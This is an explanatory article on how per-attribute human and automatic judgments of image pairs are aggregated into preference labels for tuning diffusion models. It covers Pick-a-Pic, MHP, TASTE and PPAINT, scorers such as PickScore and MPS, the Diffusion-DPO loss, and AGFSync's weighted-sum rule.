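# Building preference data for text-to-image models from judgments of separate attributes

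## How judgments of two images become training data

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out that this training does not directly capture what users value, such as close adherence to the prompt or a consistent style, so the images can be plausible and still not be what people wanted. Many developers therefore then tune the model on preference pairs. Each pair is two images made from the same prompt, one labeled "winner" and the other "loser".

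An image can be better than another in one respect and worse in a different one. For example, it may show every object the prompt names but look dull. Each respect in which people judge an image is an attribute. Common attributes are prompt alignment (how faithfully the image follows the prompt), aesthetics and detail. A per-attribute judgment is a score for one image, or a choice between two, on a single attribute. The most widely used training methods take one label per pair of images, so anyone who has collected per-attribute judgments needs an aggregation rule, which either combines the judgments of a pair into one label or drops the pair. This rule determines which pairs the model trains on and which image in each pair the training favours.

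### From noise and a prompt to an image

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models. The tutorial *Diffusion Models* (2025) sums up the idea as "noise in, data out": a fixed process gradually ruins images with random noise, and a neural network learns to undo the damage step by step. During training, a program takes a clean image $x_0$, draws random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two:

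$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the timestep, which runs from 1 to $T$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. The image is almost intact at small $t$ and almost all noise at $t=T$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, takes the noisy image, the timestep and the prompt $c$, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$ between the true noise and the prediction, and preference training reuses this error.

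To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the sampler removes some of it, and this repeats, often a few dozen times, until the image is clean. The encoded prompt enters each denoising step through parts of the network that *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) describes as cross-attention units. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt, so it is easy to produce two candidates for people to compare. According to *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), layout and pose form in the early, very noisy steps, and fine details such as digits take shape later.

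Most models run the whole process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and decode it into pixels at the end. The latent grid is 64 by 64 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 128 by 128 for the larger SDXL, two open models that recur in this research. Nearly all models also use classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler multiplies the difference between the two predictions by a chosen factor, the guidance scale. A higher scale makes the image follow the prompt more closely.

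Some newer models use a variant called flow matching, in which the network learns a velocity that carries a sample along a path from noise to a clean image. *Semantics Lead the Way* (2025) notes that this velocity has a simple relation to the quantity an ordinary diffusion model estimates, so learning either one is enough.

### The Pick-a-Pic data

The standard public source of preference pairs is Pick-a-Pic. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected it through a web application where anyone could generate images and record choices between them. The user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application replaces the rejected image with a new one and repeats this until the user changes the prompt, so an image the user likes can win several comparisons in a row. The team first tried showing four images, and showing two without a tie option, but two images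 with ties gave better engagement and better agreement between raters.

The participants came from social media and were generating images for their own purposes. Kirstain and colleagues regard this as an advantage over paid annotators, who do not know what the prompt's writer had in mind. Quality control was light. The team required a Gmail or Discord login, set a limit of 1,000 interactions that it raised from time to time, and banned people who judged implausibly fast. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5) and variants of SDXL, at a range of guidance scales.

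The first release had 583,747 training examples. Most later work uses the second, Pick-a-Pic v2, whose training set has 959,040 pairs according to *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025). Researchers usually discard the ties before training. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) reports that 12% of the pairs are ties (the two totals imply slightly less) and that 851,293 pairs remain without them. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) counts only about 59,000 distinct prompts in the whole dataset, which works out to about 14 of the remaining pairs per prompt on average. The pairs are spread very unevenly across prompts, at least in the first release. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found that 34.9% of the examples in that release used a prompt that occurred more than 50 times, although such prompts made up just 4.7% of the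 distinct ones. Tuning a model on the raw pairs gives a few persistent users, and the few subjects they chose, far more weight than everyone else.

Each record holds a prompt, two images and one overall label. The user never gives a reason. They may have clicked the left-hand image because it shows the right number of dogs or because the light is prettier, and the record is the same in both cases.

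It is harder to say how far the labels can be trusted. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues, whom they call experts, to predict the users' choices. A match scored a full point, and a prediction scored half a point if only one of the two answers was a tie. The experts scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. Some of their misses reflect intentions that an outsider could not know, so the misses are not all evidence of careless clicking by users. But even annotators with the same information often disagree when the images are close in quality. In a separate dataset that Wu et al. collected from trained annotators, agreement was 65.2% on pairs from two successive versions of Stable Diffusion and 93.1% when one image came from the much weaker model GLIDE. Label noise, meaning pair labels that are wrong or that point the wrong way for some attribute, is therefore likely to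 be heaviest among evenly matched images.

### Automatic scorers

Human choices are slow and expensive to collect, and most existing pairs have no recorded per-attribute judgments. Researchers often use scorers instead, which are models that automatically give an image a number. Several scorers build on CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector, in a shared space. The cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how closely they point in the same direction, which indicates how well the image matches the text. The CLIP score is this similarity, often with negative values set to zero and the result multiplied by 2.5. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced the factor to make scores easier to read, because raw similarities bunch together and multiplication spreads them over most of the range from zero to one.

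The table lists the common scorers. The two right-hand columns show how often each scorer picked the image people preferred on two test sets, as measured in *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025).

| Scorer | What it measures | HPDv2 test (%) | HPDv3 test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Match between image and prompt | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| Aesthetic predictor | Visual appeal of the image alone, learned from people's ratings of photographs and generated pictures | 76.8 | 59.9 |
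| ImageReward | Overall preference for a given prompt; built on the image-and-text model BLIP and trained on 137,000 human comparisons | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | Overall preference for a given prompt; CLIP fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | Overall preference for a given prompt; CLIP fine-tuned on 645,090 human choices | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| MPS | Preference for a given prompt; CLIP fine-tuned on the MHP dataset, in which people judged attributes separately | 83.5 | 64.3 |

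Wu and colleagues created both HPDv2 and HPSv2, which gives HPSv2 an advantage in that column. HPDv3 adds images from newer generators and real photographs, and every scorer does worse on it, with CLIP falling slightly below chance.

The same scorers do much better at ranking whole image generators by average score. Ma and colleagues compared each scorer's ranking with the ranking from people's choices, using the Spearman rank correlation, where 1 means identical order. The aesthetic predictor reached 0.76, PickScore 0.81 and HPSv2 0.87, but CLIP reached only 0.30. Errors on single pairs partly cancel in an average over thousands of images. This doesn't help when a scorer is used to label training pairs, because each label depends on one comparison, and on HPDv3 the best scorers in the table get about one comparison in three wrong.

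Scorers of overall preference also have a built-in balance between attributes. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt. An aggregation rule that includes PickScore as one of several scorers therefore gives some weight to aesthetics, even if PickScore's column is labeled as something else.

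### From a choice to a loss

Training needs a formula that turns "people preferred this image" into a number to minimise. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each image $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,c)$, a number for how good the image is as an answer to prompt $c$, and that the chance of one image winning depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

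$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c)=\sigma\big(r(x^w,c)-r(x^l,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The superscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and the loser, the sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a gap of 1.5 gives 0.82. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged.

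Developers of language models used to fit a separate reward model to people's choices, then run reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with a high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips both steps. DPO starts from the same goal as the older procedure, which is to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so a large $\beta$ keeps the tuned model close to the reference model.

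That goal has an exact solution. In the notation for images, the best possible model $p^*$ makes image $x$ with probability

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

It takes the reference model's probability $p_{\text{ref}}$ and scales it up for images with a high reward and down for the others. The term $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it runs over every image the model could make. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the identity on which DPO rests:

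$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The reward of an image is, up to a constant, a measure of how much likelier the ideal model makes it than the reference model does. The constant depends on the prompt alone. Both images in a pair share a prompt, so when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other, $Z(c)$ cancels. What remains contains only probabilities under the two models. With the model in training, $p_\theta$, in the place of the ideal one, the loss for a pair is

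$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Each of the two terms in the bracket is an implicit reward, the reward that the trained model expresses through how much likelier it makes an image than the reference model does.

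Diffusion models present one more obstacle. The probability of a finished image is out of reach, because the sampler could arrive at the same image through countless sequences of noisy intermediate states. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, works on single timesteps and replaces the unknown probabilities with the noise-prediction errors from ordinary training. If the trained model predicts the noise in a noised copy of an image better than the reference model does, the method counts that image as having become likelier. In the form given by Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, the loss is

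$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[(e^w_\theta-e^w_{\text{ref}})-(e^l_\theta-e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

with $e^w_\theta=\|\epsilon^w-\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t,c)\|^2$ as shorthand for the trained model's squared error on the noised winner, $e^w_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's error on the same noised image, and $e^l_\theta$ and $e^l_{\text{ref}}$ for the two errors on the loser. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs, timesteps and draws of noise. $T$ is the number of timesteps, $\omega_t$ is a weight that depends on the timestep, and $\beta$ is the strength of the tie to the reference model. The three multiply into one scale. The minus sign inside the bracket is there because a lower error means a likelier image.

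### One loss worked by hand

Suppose that at some timestep the trained model's error on the winner is 0.100 and the reference model's is 0.102. On the loser, the trained model's error is 0.110 and the reference model's is 0.109. Let the combined scale $\beta T\omega_t$ be 500.

The trained model has improved by 0.002 on the winner, a difference of −0.002, and worsened by 0.001 on the loser, so the square bracket is −0.002 − 0.001 = −0.003. Multiplying this by −500 gives a logit, the input to the logistic function, of 1.5. The model's implied probability that the labelled winner is the better image is $\sigma(1.5)=0.82$, and the loss is $-\log 0.82=0.20$, using the natural logarithm. At the start of tuning, the trained model is identical to the reference model, so every logit is 0, every probability is one half and every loss is 0.69. The model in this example has therefore already moved some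 way towards the label.

Now flip the label and leave everything else as it was. The logit becomes −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70.

The flipped label also has a larger effect on the update. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the current implicit rewards order it relative to its label. In the example, that weight is 0.18 under the original label and 0.82 under the flipped one, about four and a half times as much. This weighting is useful when the label is right and the model is wrong, because it focuses training on pairs the model still orders incorrectly. But it also gives a mislabeled pair more influence the more strongly the implicit rewards favor the correct image.

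The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the model's error on the two images, so a logit of 1.5 can arise in other ways. If the trained model had not improved on the winner at all (0.102 against 0.102) and its error on the loser had risen by 0.003, the loss would again be 0.20. Diffusion-DPO moves the model away from losing images as well as towards winning ones, so it can also move the model away from whatever was good about a losing image.

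### One bit per pair

Pham and colleagues rewrite the Diffusion-DPO loss as a binary classification problem. They put the two images in arbitrary order and set $z$ to 1 if the second is preferred and 0 if the first is. The loss is then the cross-entropy between $z$ and the model's predicted probability that the second is preferred. Apart from the images and the prompt, $z$ is the only input to training, so a slight preference and a strong one are recorded in the same way.

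Wins for quite different reasons are recorded the same way. Xu and colleagues give the example of two images for a prompt that describes a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One image may win only because the digits are legible, but the images also differ in background, pose and lighting, which the prompt doesn't specify. The loss applies the preference equally to all of these differences.

One bit cannot record a tie, so the 12% of pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 that are ties are removed before DPO training. Kirstain and colleagues kept ties when they trained the scorer PickScore on the same kind of data, using a target of one half for each image in a tied pair. Ordinary DPO has no such target, so a judgment of "no clear difference" must either be converted into a winner and a loser or be discarded. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that adding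 ties to the training data made ordinary DPO perform worse in machine translation and summarisation, while versions modified to handle ties avoided that harm and stayed closer to the reference model.

Aggregation happens just before this point. Someone who clicks on an image in Pick-a-Pic has already weighed alignment against beauty, privately and perhaps differently each time. Wu and colleagues told their annotators that the two could conflict and left the balance to them. When attributes are judged separately, the weighing follows an explicit rule that others can inspect and change. An outcome vector lists the results for one image against the other, attribute by attribute. With three attributes and a win, loss or tie on each, there are 27 possible vectors. A rule must map each of them to "first image wins", "second image wins" or "drop the pair", though some rules also use the size of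 the score differences.

Jang and colleagues describe the standard interpretation of an overall label, in which it reflects a weighted sum of rewards, $r(x,c)=\sum_i w_i r_i(x,c)$, where $r_i$ is the reward on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The label doesn't record the weights or the separate rewards, so training on it can push the model the wrong way on an attribute where the overall loser was the better image. Pairs in which each image wins on at least one attribute are called conflicting pairs.

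An invented conflicting pair can serve as a common test for the rules. The prompt is "a red cube on a blue sphere", and the two images have these scores, with higher numbers better:

| Attribute | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 8 | 6 |
| Aesthetics | 5 | 9 |
| Detail | 6 | 7 |

Different aggregation rules label this pair differently.

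## Asking people about each attribute: the MHP dataset

Every aggregation rule takes per-attribute judgments as input. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang et al., CVPR 2024) presented an early large collection of these judgments, the Multi-dimensional Human Preference (MHP) dataset.

### Prompts, images and annotators

The team, at the Chinese company Kuaishou, began with 59,396 prompts from two public collections and the company's own platform for designers. Annotators sorted the prompts into seven categories and removed the incoherent ones, which left 52,057. The largest category, people and other characters, had 13,065 prompts, about five times as many as the smallest, food, which had 2,597. GPT-4 then wrote 14,332 more prompts for the four smallest categories, bringing the total to 66,389. Afterwards, the largest category was 1.7 times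 the size of the smallest.

Nine models produced 607,541 images, about nine per prompt. More than a third came from KOLORS, Kuaishou's own diffusion model, and nearly all the rest came from Openjourney, DeepFloyd IF and three versions of Stable Diffusion. The team built 918,315 pairs from these images. Four in five pairs contain images from two different models, and the rest contain two images from the same model.

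Annotators gave each image in a pair a score from 1 to 5 on three attributes and then overall:

- **Aesthetics** covers composition, light, colour, clarity, style and atmosphere.
- **Detail quality** covers texture, blur, and distorted faces, hands or objects.
- **Semantic alignment** covers whether the image has the right things, in the right number and place, with nothing missing or added.
- **Overall** combines all of these with the annotator's own preference.

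The image with the higher score wins. Equal scores make a tie, which the dataset records as one half for each image, so MHP keeps the ties that DPO training discards. MHP does not record the margin, so 5 against 1 counts the same as 4 against 3.

Of 210 recruits, 198 passed a trial round that excluded people whose answers often differed from the majority's. The team made 170 of them annotators and 28 inspectors. Three annotators judged each pair, and the team averaged their results. Inspectors checked a fifth of the work, and the team had work redone where inspectors and annotators differed significantly. The trial round probably removed careless recruits, but it would also have removed careful ones with unusual taste. The workload was heavy, at roughly 16,000 pairs per annotator.

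### One scorer, several scores

Zhang and colleagues trained the scorer MPS on this data. It takes an image, a prompt and a list of words that stands for an attribute. For aesthetics the list is "light, color, clarity, tone, style, ambiance, artistry", and for alignment it is "quantity, attributes, position, number, location". CLIP's encoders turn the image patches, the prompt words and the attribute words into vectors. MPS then estimates how relevant each prompt word is to the attribute and hides the words that fall below a threshold. The image patches draw information only from the words that remain:

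$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}+M_a\right)V$$

Here $Q$ comes from the image patches, $K$ and $V$ from the prompt words, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The mask $M_a$ for attribute $a$ is zero for a word that stays and minus infinity for a hidden one, which gives the hidden word a weight of zero. The score is the dot product of the resulting image vector with a vector for the whole prompt, times a learned constant. For a prompt about an alpaca in a pink suit, the aesthetics mask favours "pink" and the detail mask favours "alpaca". The attribute affects the score only through the mask, so two attributes that keep the same words give an image the same score.

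Training follows PickScore's method, including its treatment of ties, but the loss adds up the errors over the three attributes and the overall question.

The table gives the percentage of MHP test labels that each scorer predicted correctly. Every scorer except the full MPS produces only one score per image, which Zhang and colleagues reused for all four columns.

| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail |
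|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 63.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 62.9 | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 |
| PickScore | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| MPS without the mask | 74.1 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 58.8 |
| MPS | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

The mask barely changes the overall score but adds 26 points on detail. Separate models for each attribute do worse than the single shared model, reaching only 76.8% on detail.

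Later users of MPS may not have had these separate scores. The code repository for *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) offered only a version trained on the overall labels, while the multi-attribute version was pending company approval. When another paper lists MPS among its scorers, the score used is probably the overall one.

### How often an attribute and the overall choice differ

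Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the winner on an attribute lost overall, but their accuracy figures imply a minimum for how often the labels differ. A scorer that gives each image a single score picks the same winner in a pair for every question. When the overall and aesthetics labels agree, the scorer is right on both or wrong on both, so any gap between its two accuracies comes from pairs whose labels differ. The aesthetic predictor is right on 82.9% of aesthetics labels and 62.9% of overall labels, so these labels differ on at least 20% of pairs. The same reasoning gives at least 19% for alignment, using the CLIP score, and at least 15% for detail, using MPS without the mask.

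These minimums count a tie against a win as a difference, and they assume that every column covers the same test pairs. The true rates could be much higher. The published figures may also be unreliable, because the results for HPS and its successor HPSv2 match to within 0.01 points in every column, which would be surprising for two different scorers.

MPS predicts the overall label less well than it predicts the label for any of the three attributes. One likely reason is that annotators weighed the attributes differently, so the overall label depends partly on who answered. MHP's averaged labels are not enough to confirm this, because a tie may mean either that all three annotators saw no difference or that two disagreed and the third was undecided.

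### Five designers on every comparison

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) kept the individual answers. The researchers paid ten professional designers to compare posters, logos, flyers and similar work from four recent image models. One panel of five judged mood and tone, visual hierarchy, colour harmony, typography and overall preference. A second panel judged whether the colours, layout and text matched the prompt, as well as overall preference. Each of these nine questions had its own 80 prompts, with six pairs per prompt, for a total of 4,320 comparisons and 21,600 choices. Designers could not declare a tie.

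The five designers often disagreed. All five chose the same image in 17.3% of comparisons, four of five agreed in 36.1%, and the remaining 46.6% split three to two. If they had chosen at random, these figures would be about 6%, 31% and 63%. Zhu and colleagues report Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two people rank the images identically and averages 0 when they rank at random. It ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for correct text, so two designers ordered a pair of images the same way about 55% of the time on colour harmony and 61% on text. The same calculation on HPDv2's test images, limited to the four best generators, gives a τ of 0.30, or 65% agreement.

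A three-to-two split could come from individual noise or from camps with opposed tastes. Zhu and colleagues rule out camps because the majority's choices seldom ran in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Circles were rarer than under random voting on all nine questions, though the difference was statistically significant on only four. But lasting differences in taste between users remain a possible explanation, because the majority in a panel divided into camps of three and two would always follow the larger camp and never produce a circle.

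### Scores and choices from the same experts

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked the same experts for both scores, which MHP's annotators gave, and choices, which TASTE's designers made. Their dataset, PPAINT, has 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five specialists for each category. The specialists first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colouring, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs per category on the same five criteria, with ties allowed.

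The experts agreed more when they chose between two paintings than when they rated each one. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. On the same pairs, all five experts agreed 42.4% of the time when they chose directly and 28.7% when the team inferred their choices from their ratings. Part of the reason is that people use a rating scale differently. One expert averaged 2.30 and another 3.65. However, the experts always rated first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. The choices also took about 108 hours of work, compared with 7 for the ratings.

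The ratings supplied a common scale. The team gave each painting a score that rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses, as in the Elo system for chess players. A few paintings on which the experts' ratings closely agreed served as anchors. After each pass through the comparisons, the procedure pulled the anchors' scores part of the way back towards their rated level, and at the end it converted all the scores to the 1–5 scale. The team then repeated the work with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two methods' scores differed by 0.16 points on average with anchors and 0.28 without them, but the methods ranked the paintings in almost the same order in both cases.

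So the kind of judgment to collect depends on the aggregation rule. Choices are enough for a rule that counts wins, but a rule that adds scores requires a scale on which one point means the same for every attribute. Even anchored ratings only partly meet this requirement.

### Two kinds of disagreement

The cube-and-sphere pair, where A wins on alignment and B wins on the other attributes, shows disagreement between attributes. This disagreement would remain even if every annotator gave identical scores. It differs from disagreement between annotators, where two people judge the same attribute and choose different images.

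An overall label mixes how annotators score each attribute with how much they care about it. Suppose two annotators both accept all six scores in the example, but one cares most about alignment and the other about beauty. They will choose different images, and the data will look noisy even though they agree on every score. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason for asking about attributes separately.

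| Data | Same pair judged on several attributes | Annotators per pair | Disagreement it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | No | 1 | Neither |
| MHP | Yes | 3, averaged | Between attributes |
| TASTE | No | 5 | Between annotators |
| PPAINT | Yes | 5 | Both |

Asking about separate attributes does not always increase agreement among annotators. In TASTE's first panel, designers agreed more on overall preference (τ of 0.16) than on any of the four attributes. In the second panel, they agreed more on text and layout than on overall preference. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ between questions, but it suggests that annotators agree more when a question has a checkable answer.

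### Whether one impression colours the rest

Separate questions are only useful if people judge each attribute independently. In MHP, each annotator scored all three attributes and the overall question on one screen, so a strong impression in one respect could have changed their other scores, which is known as a halo effect.

The most direct evidence comes from *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), in which 47 people ranked sets of four faces presented as AI-generated. Two in each set were real photographs, so the team could compare images of similar fidelity. Of the two photographs, people tended to rank higher the one they found more attractive, even when asked to judge "image fidelity/quality". The effect was larger when they were asked for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028), so precise wording reduces it but does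 not remove it. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, and a sharper photograph may make a face look more attractive.

Mannering and colleagues found the same leaning in MPS. Of the 40 facial features they edited one at a time, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the MPS score, at 0.49. If they used the released version of MPS, this result applies to its overall score and doesn't show that the separate attribute scores have the same problem.

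Correlation between attributes is weaker evidence, because some images really are better in every way. *TIQA* (2026) collected ratings of overall quality and of text quality for 1,500 images from ten generators. The two ratings had a correlation of about 0.78 across images and 0.98 across generator averages. Good generators tend to be good at both, and most MHP pairs compare images from two different generators. The attributes' definitions also overlap, so a blurry image loses on clarity under aesthetics and again under detail.

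*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) compared people's judgments with GPT-4o's on the same image pairs. More than 40 AI researchers judged six attributes and overall quality, with one person per pair. Their overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except whether the requested objects were present. Their ratings of some attributes also correlated with each other, while GPT-4o's attribute ratings were almost unrelated. People may have a halo effect that GPT-4o lacks, or GPT-4o's ratings may simply be noisy, since noisy ratings correlate weakly with everything and GPT-4o's correlated with people's at only 0.34 to 0.50 on the six attributes.

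The halo in MHP cannot be complete, because its aesthetics and detail labels differ on at least 22% of pairs, by the earlier reasoning about accuracy gaps. Noise in the detail labels is unlikely to explain all of this, since MPS predicts them correctly 85% of the time. The strength of the halo may also depend on the annotators. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) reports that annotators in Europe separated visual appeal from similarity to a reference image more than annotators in Africa did, and those in Southeast Asia separated them least.

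Even a mild halo effect can change a training label. Suppose an annotator scores image B's alignment 8 instead of 6 because they like how it looks. Alignment is then tied, and since B still wins on aesthetics and detail, the pair changes from a conflict to a case of dominance. A rule that keeps only pairs won on every attribute, or one that works from yes/no checklists, would then receive no indication that the cube is in the wrong place in B.

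## Adding up weighted scores: AGFSync

The simplest aggregation rule is to multiply each attribute's score by a weight, add up the results, and choose the image with the higher total as the preferred one. With equal weights, image A in the cube-and-sphere pair scores 6.33 and image B scores 7.33, so B is the preferred image.

Only the gaps between the two images matter. A leads by 2 points on alignment and trails by 4 on aesthetics and 1 on detail. If alignment has weight $w$ and the other two attributes share the rest equally, A's lead in the total is

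$$2w-\tfrac{4+1}{2}(1-w)=4.5w-2.5$$

which is positive once $w$ exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56. This flip point depends on how the other two attributes divide the remaining weight. If all of it goes to detail, A wins from $w=1/3$. If all of it goes to aesthetics, A needs more than 2/3.

*AGFSync* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a weighted sum to build training pairs without human judgments. It appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

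### From a written prompt to a training pair

The language model GPT-3.5 wrote 45,834 prompts in twelve categories, such as landscapes, food and abstract art. Another language model, Gemini Pro, turned each prompt into questions that should be answered "yes" if the image is correct, such as whether it contains acacia trees. After the team removed duplicates, 414,172 questions remained, about nine per prompt.

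The image model then made eight candidate images for each prompt, each starting from different noise. To make the candidates more varied, An and colleagues also added a little random noise to the encoded prompt, which they acknowledge can weaken the match between image and prompt.

Three automatic judges scored every candidate. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, went through the question list, and the percentage of correct answers became the VQA score (for "visual question answering"). The CLIP score was the usual cosine similarity times 100. VILA, a model that learned from people's comments on images, supplied an aesthetic score, also rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The total for an image $x$ was

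$$S(x)=0.35\,s_{\text{VQA}}(x)+0.55\,s_{\text{CLIP}}(x)+0.10\,s_{\text{Aes}}(x)$$

The candidate with the highest total became the winner and the one with the lowest became the loser. The team discarded the other six and trained on the pairs with Diffusion-DPO for 1,000 steps. For SDXL, the whole process took about 41 hours, including three hours of training.

Pairing the best and worst of eight candidates gives a wide gap in total score, so small scoring errors are less likely to reverse the label. The winner can still have the lower value on one of the three scores. The rule also never drops a prompt, so if all eight candidates are poor, the least poor one becomes a winner. Because every correct answer is "yes", the questions are good at catching missing objects, but an image with an object not in the prompt can pass all of them.

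### What the trained models gained

An and colleagues tested the models on TIFA, a benchmark of 4,000 prompts with question lists. Stable Diffusion 1.5's VQA score rose from 77.1 to 78.7, and its aesthetic score rose from 48.0 to 49.1. SDXL's VQA score rose from 82.0 to 83.3, and its aesthetic score rose from 60.9 to 65.2. The researchers used the same kinds of scorer to label the training data and to evaluate the models, so part of the gain may reflect the scorers' biases.

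GPT-4V, which was not used for the labelling, preferred the tuned SDXL to the original in 62% of comparisons. The team checked GPT-4V's judgment with 58 graduate students, who agreed with its overall preference 78% of the time. But the students saw only nine pairs, and GPT-4V had preferred the AGFSync image in all nine, so the check could not reveal cases where GPT-4V wrongly preferred the original.

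SDXL improved most on aesthetics, which had the smallest weight in the formula. The weights determine which image wins each pair, but how far the model then moves on an attribute also depends on how easily training changes that attribute. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on a random fifth of the pairs raised the aesthetic score to 49.1, the same as training on all of them. The VQA score reached only 77.4 with that fifth and kept rising as the team added data.

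### Tests of other weights and other scores

An and colleagues chose the weights by grid search. They tried values from 0.30 to 0.60 for CLIP and for VQA, and from 0.05 to 0.20 for aesthetics, which allows 24 combinations that add up to 1. They report the winning combination but no results for the other 23. They capped the aesthetics weight because too much could slightly harm the match with the prompt, and this cap excluded equal weights from the search. Developers can also fit the weights to people's overall choices, as in the scorer VisionReward.

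An and colleagues tested different combinations of scores. For each combination, they built a separate set of labels, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on those labels and evaluated the trained model on TIFA.

| Scores used for the labels | CLIP | VQA | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 27.0 | 77.1 | 48.0 |
| CLIP | 27.2 | 77.7 | 47.3 |
| VQA | 27.1 | 77.4 | 45.7 |
| Aesthetic | 27.0 | 76.8 | 48.6 |
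| CLIP and VQA | 27.2 | 77.5 | 47.0 |
| CLIP and aesthetic | 27.2 | 77.8 | 47.2 |
| VQA and aesthetic | 27.1 | 77.2 | 48.2 |
| PickScore | 27.1 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| CLIP, VQA and aesthetic | 27.3 | 78.7 | 49.1 |

Training on labels from the VQA score alone lowered the aesthetic score by 2.3 points, and training on labels from aesthetics alone lowered the VQA score by 0.3 points. One would expect this harm from conflicting pairs.

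The last row is harder to explain because the model trained on all three scores did better on aesthetics than the one trained on aesthetics alone, although aesthetics had a weight of only 0.10. The results for pairs of scores give no reason to expect this gain, and the model trained on CLIP and aesthetics fell below the untuned model. An and colleagues report no repeat runs, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

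### Score scale as a hidden weight

A score's influence depends on both its weight in the formula and how much it varies between images. If the judges had marked alignment in the cube-and-sphere pair out of 100 instead of 10, they would have given A 80 and B 60. With equal weights and the other scores unchanged, A would then win by 30.33 to 25.33, which flips the label even though the judgments and weights are the same.

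All three AGFSync scores nominally run from 0 to 100, but they fall in very different parts of that range. An and colleagues report the average gap between winner and loser on each score. Multiplying each gap by that score's weight gives a rough measure of the score's real influence.

| Score | Weight | Average gap | Weight × gap | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 0.35 | 27.49 | 9.62 | 66% |
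| CLIP | 0.55 | 5.34 | 2.94 | 20% |
| Aesthetic | 0.10 | 19.48 | 1.95 | 13% |

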